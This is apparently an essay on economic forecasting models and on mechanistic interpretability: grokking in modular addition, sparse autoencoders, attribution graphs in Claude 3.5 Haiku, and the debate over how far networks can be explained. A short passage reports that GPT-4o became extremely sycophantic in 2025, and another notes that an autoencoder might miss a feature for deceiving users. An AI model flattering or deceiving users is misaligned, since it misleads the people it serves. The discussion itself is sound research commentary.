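Some economists hope that agent-based models will do best in crises. DSGE models are usually solved by treating the economy as close to its normal state, which can leave out the feedback that turns a slump into a crash. Hommes and Poledna (2026), in *Forecasting economic crises*, use an agent-based model to forecast crises in the euro area. *The Free-Market Algorithm* (2026), a preprint that reports its own model's performance, gives a less encouraging result. Over nine years, its agent-based model had an average error for Austrian growth of 1.22 percentage points,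 compared with 0.91 for the Austrian institute WIFO and 1.15 for the European Commission. The model had the smallest error only when the crisis years were excluded, at 0.42 points compared with 0.48 for WIFO and 0.72 for the Commission.

### Which model for which question

A small statistical model is the sensible place to start when forecasting next year's inflation or output under a familiar policy, since models with detailed foundations have rarely beaten one by much. It is a poor choice for deciding whether to adopt a new inflation target, because that decision depends on how people would respond. A DSGE model describes those responses, although its answer is reliable only if its assumptions about expectations are. A HANK model can also show who gains and who loses, because it includes households that differ from one another instead of a single representative household.

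Agent-based models are most useful for disruptions that spread unevenly between industries. For example, Poledna and colleagues used their model, which divides firms into 64 industries, to study Austria's COVID-19 lockdowns. These models are only partly protected against Lucas's critique. The households and firms in the Austrian model keep updating their forecasts of growth and inflation, so they would gradually adapt to a government that held unemployment too low. But they learn only from past figures, so a credible announcement would not affect them until inflation had changed. Their other rules of thumb would also stay the same under any policy.

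## A small network that learned modular addition

Researchers can retrain a neural network under different conditions and record all of its internal activity, whereas economists can't rerun the 1960s under a different policy or record what every household expected. Researchers have tried all three starting points on networks that learned modular addition, a simple kind of arithmetic.

The task is addition modulo p, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, since four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. With p = 113, 100 + 50 gives 37.

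In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial tasks of this kind. They found that accuracy on examples kept out of training could rise from chance to perfect long after the networks had fitted their training examples, and they called this grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer transformer. Transformers, which language models also use, have a mechanism called attention that combines information from different positions in the input. Here the input is two numbers and an equals sign. The attention layer feeds 512 units, or neurons, and the output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, 30 per cent were for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right, but its test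 accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100 per cent. (An epoch is one pass through the training data, which in this experiment meant one update of the weights.)

### Addition with waves

Nanda and colleagues concluded that this network adds numbers by turning them into angles. They used mechanistic interpretability, which explains a trained network from its internal features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for a property of the input, and a circuit is a set of connected features or units that together carry out a computation.

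1. It converts a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same for b, for a few values of the frequency k. These are positions on a circle, and k is how many times the numbers from 0 to p go round it.
2. It multiplies these values together to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle, as in the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
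3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is just a weighted sum of the two results from step 2.
4. It adds up these scores over all the frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

With p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1, the number 3 is at 154.3 degrees on the circle, with cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, and 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. Step 2 gives 0.623 and 0.782, which are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the angle for 1. The answer c = 1 therefore scores 0.623² + 0.782² = 1. No other answer scores as high, because the score is the cosine of (8 − c)/7 of a turn, which equals 1 only when 8 − c is a multiple of 7, and c = 1 is the only answer for which it is.

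| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but others widen its lead, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another. The extra frequencies matter more when p is large. With p = 113 and k = 1 alone, the right answer beats its neighbours by only 0.15 per cent. The trained network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59.

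### Testing the algorithm by removing parts

The waves in the weights might have been a side effect, so Nanda and colleagues tested what happened when they removed parts of the network's computation. They measured the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. The intact network had a test loss of 0.00000024, compared with 4.73 for giving all 113 answers equal probability.

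Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Keeping only ten combinations of neuron activity, one for the sine and one for the cosine at each key frequency, halved the loss. Removing only those ten combinations raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

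This is much better evidence than the microprocessor lesions provided. Jonas and Kording removed transistors without a theory of what any of them did, but here one can predict from the proposed algorithm which removals should hurt performance. The network also does slightly better with only the parts that the algorithm needs, so the rest seems to be noise.

The evidence for step 2 is less direct. The tests on the scores and the ten combinations show that the network has and uses the cosine and sine of the combined angle, but not how it gets them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for over 85 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activity. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

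### What happened before the jump

After working out the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues examined checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. They defined two progress measures, numbers that change gradually while a circuit forms. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the scores, and it measures how well the new circuit would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed, and it measures how well the network could do without the circuit.

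| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

At first the network fits the training pairs without using the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the training and test curves hardly move, but the network gradually comes to rely on the new circuit, even for pairs it has already memorised. Test accuracy stays low in this phase because the memorising components still add large errors to the scores for unseen pairs. It jumps when those components disappear, after the circuit has formed.

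Weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent, drives the change by shrinking every weight a little at each update, in this case by a thousandth. A weight that the gradient does not maintain therefore halves about every 700 updates. The circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so the network can shed the memorising weights once the circuit works. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, these networks did not grok. With enough training data, test and training loss fell at the same time.

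*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, still describes grokking in much this way. However, both progress measures use the five frequencies of the finished network, so nobody can calculate them until training is over and someone has worked out the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues also said they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

Training may leave vestiges, as evolution left the laryngeal nerve's detour. The embedding (the table of numbers that represents each input) contained a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly used. It could be left over from a circuit that was displaced by others during training, though this can't be confirmed from the finished weights.

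### Explaining the delay without the circuit

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained the delay using a single aggregate variable, the overall size of the weights. They plotted loss against weight size and found that the training curve typically looks like an L and the test curve like a U. If the weights start large, training soon reaches the flat part of the L, where training loss is low but test loss is still high. Weight decay then slowly moves the network towards the bottom of the U. Using this explanation, they produced grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and got rid of it in networks trained on arithmetic.

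Their account gives people a way to intervene that requires no knowledge of sines or cosines. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui found grokking even in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. The delay can therefore occur in models with no neurons, so it is weak evidence of what a particular network has learned.

In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed an explanation that describes each circuit only by how efficiently it uses its weights. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, but a circuit that adds correctly needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Weight decay should therefore favour the general circuit only above some critical amount of data. They predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose its test accuracy if training continued on too few examples, and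 that a network trained on close to the critical amount would settle at partial accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that experiments confirmed both effects, which Varma and colleagues called ungrokking and semi-grokking.

### Why training finds waves

None of this explains why the network uses waves. Depen Morwani and colleagues gave an early answer in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023). The margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer. They proved that, for a simple network with one hidden layer and a particular limit on the size of the weights, the margin is largest when each neuron uses a single frequency and the neurons together use every frequency.

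The example with p = 7 gives a rough idea of why. Suppose the weights on the frequencies add up to 1. If all the weight is on k = 1, the margin is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If the weight is split equally among the three frequencies, the margin is 3.5 / 3 = 1.17.

For p = 113, this theory predicts 56 frequencies, but the transformer used five. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that networks use far fewer frequencies once they have more than one hidden layer or trainable embeddings. They also proved that a few frequencies can be enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. By their formula, four frequencies chosen at random for p = 113 give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. If p were 10,000 times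 as large, twelve frequencies would be enough for the same chance.

More recent theories describe the training itself, because a theorem about the best solution doesn't show that training will reach it. Daniel Kunin and colleagues, in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), analysed a two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs. They represented each number by a shifted copy of a fixed pattern. In one example, the pattern combined three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and their theory predicts that the network will learn the waves in separate steps. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to sums of longer sequences and derives that networks learn frequencies in order of importance.

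In the usual version of the task, no frequency is more important than another. If we multiply every number by the same factor modulo 113, correct sums stay correct, but frequency 14 may become frequency 15. The task therefore can't determine which frequencies a network learns. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the selection to the random starting weights. In their experiments with p = 23, each of 512 neurons ended up with a single frequency, and all 11 frequencies appeared. They proved for a simplified network that the frequencies in a neuron compete during training, and that the one that starts out strongest and has the best-aligned input and output waves wins.

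The required alignment follows from a short calculation. Suppose a neuron adds cos(wa + φ) and cos(wb + φ), where w is 2πk/p and φ is the wave's starting angle, and squares the result. This gives

2 cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)]

The sum a + b now appears inside a cosine, as the algorithm requires, but with a starting angle of 2φ. The neuron's output weights must therefore form a wave with the same doubled angle, which is what He and colleagues found in trained networks. Each neuron also contributes unwanted terms that depend on its own φ. These terms cancel when there are many neurons with starting angles spread evenly around the circle.

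*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves a similar result for a wider class of operations that includes modular addition. Training leaves each neuron with one representation, the general counterpart of a frequency, and under some conditions it is almost always the one that started out strongest. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues, however, that earlier work has not fully answered the question, because an analysis that begins by writing the weights as waves assumes that waves are relevant. It tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data instead.

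The earlier proofs are still valid despite this objection, since a mathematician may write the weights in any convenient form. But a theorist who had never seen inside a trained network might not have thought to use this form. A bigger limitation is that most of these results concern two-layer networks simpler than the 2023 transformer, so they only suggest why it ended up with the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) hope for a general theory of training that mostly predicts coarse averages.

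### Clock and pizza

Within months of the 2023 result, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that similar networks could add in a different way. They gave the name "clock" to the algorithm described above and called the other one "pizza" because it works with points inside the circle.

A pizza network takes the midpoint between the positions of a and b. For 3 and 5 with p = 7, the midpoint is at an angle of 205.7 degrees. Doubling this gives 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. The network can do the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. This means it doesn't have to multiply a's values by b's, which is hard for ordinary layers of neurons.

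The midpoint method works poorly when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The score for each answer is therefore the clock's score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. With k = 1 and p = 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. The clock gives that answer a score of 1 each time, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. A network can make up for this by using several frequencies, since two numbers that are opposite each other at one frequency are usually closer at another.

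Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the clock and pizza algorithms apart. They trained networks with p = 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention held constant. In a constant-attention network reduced to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. As they increased the strength of attention, networks shifted from pizza to clock, and wider networks shifted at higher strengths.

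Both kinds of network answer every question correctly, so no test of their answers could distinguish them. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern about larger systems, where two networks that perform equally well in training may behave differently in new situations.

Zhong and colleagues also found many networks that fitted neither description. Among their transformers with perfect test accuracy, only 34 per cent of those with one layer and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers met their strict criterion for circular embeddings. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left most of these to be analysed later.

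### One algorithm or two?

If small changes to a network produce unrelated algorithms for the same task, explaining one network tells us little about the next. Later researchers have mostly argued that the clock and the pizza are related. McCracken and colleagues treat both as versions of one strategy, in which each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates and the right answer is the one that belongs to every set. The strategy resembles an old method for finding a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. In a network with a prime p, the sets have no sharp boundaries, so McCracken and colleagues call the strategy an approximate version of the method.

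At that level of description the two are the same algorithm, but so are many procedures that differ in detail. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' own clock networks and looked at the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency. These inputs filled a disc, as they did in a pizza network, whereas in a true clock they should form a circle. The strength of the neurons' activity also depended on a − b, which was supposed to identify a pizza network.

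They then compared hundreds of trained networks by where each neuron responds most strongly. On a scale where zero means no difference, networks with ordinary attention differed from those with constant attention by about 0.03. Both kinds differed by at least 0.17 from a simpler network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding their embeddings.

This is good evidence that the two are much closer than Zhong and colleagues thought, but it doesn't show that they are identical. The small difference of 0.03 was statistically significant. Zhong and colleagues had also designed a measure to rule out the clock, based on whether the scores respond in the same way to changes in a and in b. On that measure the difference was 0.78, which is large even on the later paper's reading. The theorem that excludes the clock also assumes that every neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave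 in b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain a term in a + b, so attention does a little of the multiplying. The two now seem to differ in degree, with most of the computation done as in the pizza.

The 2023 account of the transformer therefore needs a correction at step 2. The key frequencies and the final scoring have held up well, but the neurons probably do most of what Nanda and colleagues described as multiplication, by adding waves and then bending the result. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had only run every possible input through the layer of neurons to check that it doubles the angle. It explains the doubling as numerical integration, in which each neuron supplies one term of a sum that approximates an integral.

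### The order of the findings

The accuracy curves came first, in 2022, and without them nobody would have known there was a delay to explain. The account based on the size of the weights followed later that year and did not rely on the circuit. It explained how to cause or prevent the delay, but not how any network adds.

Researchers worked out how the network adds by studying its parts, and traced its history in detail afterward. Someone who had all the checkpoints but didn't know which frequencies mattered would have seen the weights shrink, but could not have separated the growing circuit from the fading memorization. Once the frequencies were known, researchers could learn from the checkpoints, but not from the finished network, that the circuit had been forming for thousands of epochs before accuracy rose.

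The theories of why waves arise also mostly followed from looking inside networks. *Alternating Gradient Flows* cites the waves that others had found in trained networks and presents their origin as an open problem. An exception came in 2023, when Andrey Gromov constructed a solution for a simpler network in which each neuron has a single frequency. In fluid mechanics, by contrast, engineers had a reliable aggregate equation long before anyone could derive it from molecules. The accuracy curve for modular addition was not that kind of equation, because it showed the jump but did not predict when the next network would make one.

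## Language models examined through their parts

A large language model is a transformer, like the network that learned modular addition, but it is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. It has billions of weights, while the addition network had a little over 200,000. Nanda and colleagues could also check their account against the formula for addition, but nobody has a formula for the next word. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes some researchers observing how a model responds to different prompts, much as behavioural psychologists would, and others looking inside it with methods inspired by neuroscience. Researchers who look inside must first decide what the parts are.

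### Why neurons are poor units

A typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to interpret even though they are the obvious parts to examine. Researchers call such units polysemantic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, are also polysemantic, as are many neurons in animals.

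The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a pattern across many neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features with the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which are arrows at 120 degrees to each other. Multiplying the activity by a feature's pattern, neuron by neuron, and adding up the results gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present. If only B is present, the readings are −0.5 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C, and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only B. If A and B are both present, each has a reading of only 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only for features that rarely occur together, which is true of most topics in a large body of text.

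Neither neuron in this example stands for any one feature. The first neuron's activation rises for A and falls for B and C. Real networks have room for far more features. Two random directions among 1,000 neurons are typically only about two degrees from a right angle, so one feature hardly affects the reading of another.

### Extracting features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that people train to undo superposition. It turns the recorded activity x into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activity from that list:

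f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets b. In a common version, training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature strengths. The method depends on this penalty. Describing the activity (−0.5, 0.87) neuron by neuron takes two numbers, whose sizes add up to 1.37. Describing it as feature B at strength 1 takes one number and gives a smaller penalty. Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages in which it is most active.

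An autoencoder describes a layer's activity but not what the layer does. A transcoder takes a layer's input and predicts its output, so it can stand in for the layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a version used at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. All the layers of a transformer read from a shared running total and add their results to it. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the total at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. For the third layer, the equations are

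a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where x₃ is the running total at layer 3, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature strengths at each layer, and ŷ₃ approximates what the neurons of layer 3 would have produced. JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero.

The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. When features replaced the neurons in the test model, its most likely next token stayed the same for half the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, but the mismatches show that the replacement isn't a complete account of the model.

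### From features to a graph

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms to the replacement model for whatever its features miss, and keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. The corrected model gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt, though it may compute it by different steps.

With attention fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and corrections. An earlier feature contributes its activity times the weight of the connection. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between nodes. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes those that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about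 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so researchers group related features by hand.

The graph does not show why attention moved information from one position to another. Ameisen and colleagues gave the test model the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the first letter of its acronym. The graph shows how "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to "DAG", but "National" has almost no influence in it, probably because that word mainly affects where attention goes.

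### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it could work out the state first. The graph contains a two-step route:

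1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital.
3. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that favour the word "Austin".

A shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing feature activity in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and Austin features but hardly affected the capital-naming ones, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming features made the model continue with something other than a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

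The last result is the most convincing, because random damage would be very unlikely to produce the capital of the right state. Some of the effects on other features are less informative, because the experimental method guarantees part of their agreement with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the output. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects. On Woodward's account, the Texas features are a cause of the answer. But nobody showed that the labelled features would be enough on their own to produce it. Nanda and colleagues did show this kind of sufficiency for addition, by removing nearly everything else.

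The method has also found steps that can't be seen in the output alone. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Changing them there altered the last word, but changing them at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

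"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### Are the features really in the model?

A feature with a sensible label may come from the method or the person reading the examples rather than from the model. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls this a key challenge for the field. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automatic scoring system rated the features from these transformers about as interpretable as those from trained ones.

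A random network still receives real text, and different words produce different activity in it, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to a particular word. A high interpretability score is therefore poor evidence that training produced a feature or that the model uses it. The result doesn't undermine the Sacramento experiment, because a random network contains no information about state capitals to redirect.

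In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compare autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Some types of autoencoder were more consistent. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the model's activity but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

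*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network has no single correct decomposition, and that we should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Similarly, two maps can divide a country into different regions and both be good for finding a road. I find this argument persuasive for claims that something is present, which people can test by intervening. It doesn't help with claims that something is absent, because a feature for deceiving the user that is missing from one autoencoder might appear in another trained with a different seed.

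In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Curt Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attention heads that did a particular job sometimes changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same, and similar algorithms appeared in models of different sizes. Different heads in one network can therefore carry out the same algorithm, which is an example of multiple realization. This favours explanations that describe what the heads do over explanations that depend on a particular head. Most studies of circuits still examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues note in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026).

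### The case for starting higher up

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that mechanistic interpretability starts in the wrong place.

1. Complex systems have huge numbers of parts with many weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists can't easily reduce them to simple mechanisms, so they study higher-level patterns. Meteorologists don't follow molecules, for example.
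2. Today's AI models are complex systems, and their complexity is part of what makes them capable.
3. An explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, but the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. If a paragraph could explain them, a far smaller model could probably do the same work.
4. A shorter description loses rare cases, which is often where the dangers are.
5. Researchers should therefore start from high-level patterns of activity.

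Meteorologists can ignore molecules because, once they know the air's density, velocity and temperature, the molecular details are almost irrelevant to tomorrow's forecast. The comparison with weather assumes that a similar set of variables exists for a language model's answers, but nobody has found one. Researchers have also explained some complex systems, such as the fly's feeding circuit, by studying their parts.

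Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, and take this as a sign that single components reveal little. But researchers could also damage any one of nearly half the microprocessor's transistors without stopping any of the games, and engineers still explain the chip from its parts.

Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism because mechanisms can contain other mechanisms, and a mechanistic explanation need not favour the smallest parts. Features, for example, are patterns across many neurons, as are the "representations" that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study. The two sides therefore disagree less about the size of the units than about how to find them and whether to trace the connections between them.

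Most questions about a language model can be answered without explaining the whole model. The point about terabytes is a good objection to a complete explanation, since a terabyte is a billion kilobytes and a kilobyte holds about a paragraph. But a paragraph can explain how to look up a name in a telephone directory, even though it can't summarise the directory. Similarly, a few groups of features account for much of the answer "Austin", without a description of everything else the model has stored about Texas.

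How far such partial explanations can go depends on whether a model mostly uses general procedures or stores special cases. The addition network used a four-step procedure, and a few lines of code could replace it, as the third premise implies. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use "explanatory optimism" for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let a network generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false. The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku is mixed, because the graphs were satisfying for a quarter of the prompts and the failures could come from the model or the tools.

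The premise about rare cases is the hardest to answer. A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous response needs assurance about prompts that nobody has traced, and tracing the Dallas prompt does not provide it. Starting at a higher level does not solve this problem, because a pattern for honesty averaged over hundreds of examples is also a compressed description and discards more detail than an attribution graph does.

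### What the research has delivered

Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the returns from the field's research "roughly nonexistent". In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence, but on another dataset it responded to quite different ones. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, but they became less effective when the task's format changed slightly. Autoencoders that DeepMind later used to detect harmful intent in users' messages did worse than a simple baseline. In March 2025, DeepMind announced that it was giving this work lower priority.

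Potts (2025) replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that studying the insides of networks has often improved them. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used such a method in 2013 to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, helped people design newer kinds of language model. Some of Potts's other examples are less clearly interpretability. He counts almost any careful analysis of how networks learn, which makes successes easier to find.

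Potts largely agrees with the critics about safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the problem. Potts writes that he still has no success story. His examples show that "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh a description of interpretability as a whole, but in 2025 it was nearly accurate for safety.

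### The argument from irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram reaches a conclusion similar to Hendrycks and Hiscott's from computational irreducibility, the idea that some processes have no shortcut. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024), he trained systems much simpler than neural networks. In one, each cell follows either rule 4 or rule 146 of the elementary cellular automata at each step, and the goal was a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. He randomly changed one choice of rule at a time and kept the changes that did not make the result worse. The search easily succeeded, but most of the solutions looked complicated, as if they happened to work. A person can reach the same goal by using rule 146 in a single well-chosen place, but the search usually doesn't find this solution.

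His argument has four steps:

- Training keeps whatever works, whether or not people can understand it.
- Most of the programs that work are complicated, and probably irreducible.
- An irreducible process has no general explanation shorter than the process itself.
- Forcing networks to be understandable would therefore cost them much of their power.

In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball expects engineers to make neural networks fairly predictable, but thinks that laws demanding perfect explanations will age badly.

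The second step is the weakest, because a complicated appearance is not evidence of irreducibility. The network that learned modular addition also looked like a mass of arbitrary numbers until someone found the waves. Wolfram's search accepts any change that doesn't worsen the result, so it has no bias towards simpler solutions. Weight decay pushes neural networks towards solutions with smaller weights, and in the addition network that favoured the circuit people could understand. Language models may contain much less of this kind of order, but Wolfram's small systems can't show whether they do.

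Irreducibility also limits prediction more directly than it limits explanation. To explain how the model produced the word "Austin", Lindsey and colleagues needed to know what its steps were for. They could run the model and record every step, so they did not need a shortcut to predict the word. A shortcut matters when running the model would be dangerous, or when someone wants to know what it will do in situations that no one can set up in advance.

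Even then, the question may not concern every detail. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, even though nobody can predict each of its moves without running it. Similarly, Israeli and Goldenfeld could often predict a coarse version of a cellular automaton's pattern when they could not predict its individual cells. Wolfram himself allows for "pockets" of reducibility, and gives the smooth training curves of large networks as an example. He questions whether the pockets will coincide with anything people care about. That doubt is reasonable, and the only way to resolve it is to look for pockets one question at a time.

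Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, offers what he calls a proof by contradiction. If a set of readable rules fully described a language model, it would be an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built by writing down specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Expert systems are weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set can exist. But the history of expert systems shows only that the rules people wrote by interviewing specialists were weak. That doesn't rule out stronger readable rules, such as ones extracted from a trained model. Cheng also argues that human concepts are discrete while networks are continuous, yet Nanda and colleagues described their network's continuous angles with sines and cosines. Cheng accepts that partial explanations of features and circuits have scientific and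 safety value.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers who study the insides of models also disagree about how much they should try to explain. Ambitious interpretability aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defends this aim by arguing that networks, like organisms, work under constraints that produce recurring designs people can discover. It estimates that the work will take about as much effort as understanding biological networks, and acknowledges that most results so far concerned small models while the leading models were growing much faster. Two years later, *Unboxing the Black Box* still described the research as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger ones.

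Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and later joined Google DeepMind, set out the alternative with his colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They recommend starting from a concrete safety problem, measuring progress on a task that stands in for it, and trying simple methods before complicated ones. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing that full understanding is still worth pursuing. He is optimistic partly because language models trained with nearly all their weights at zero have much simpler circuits.

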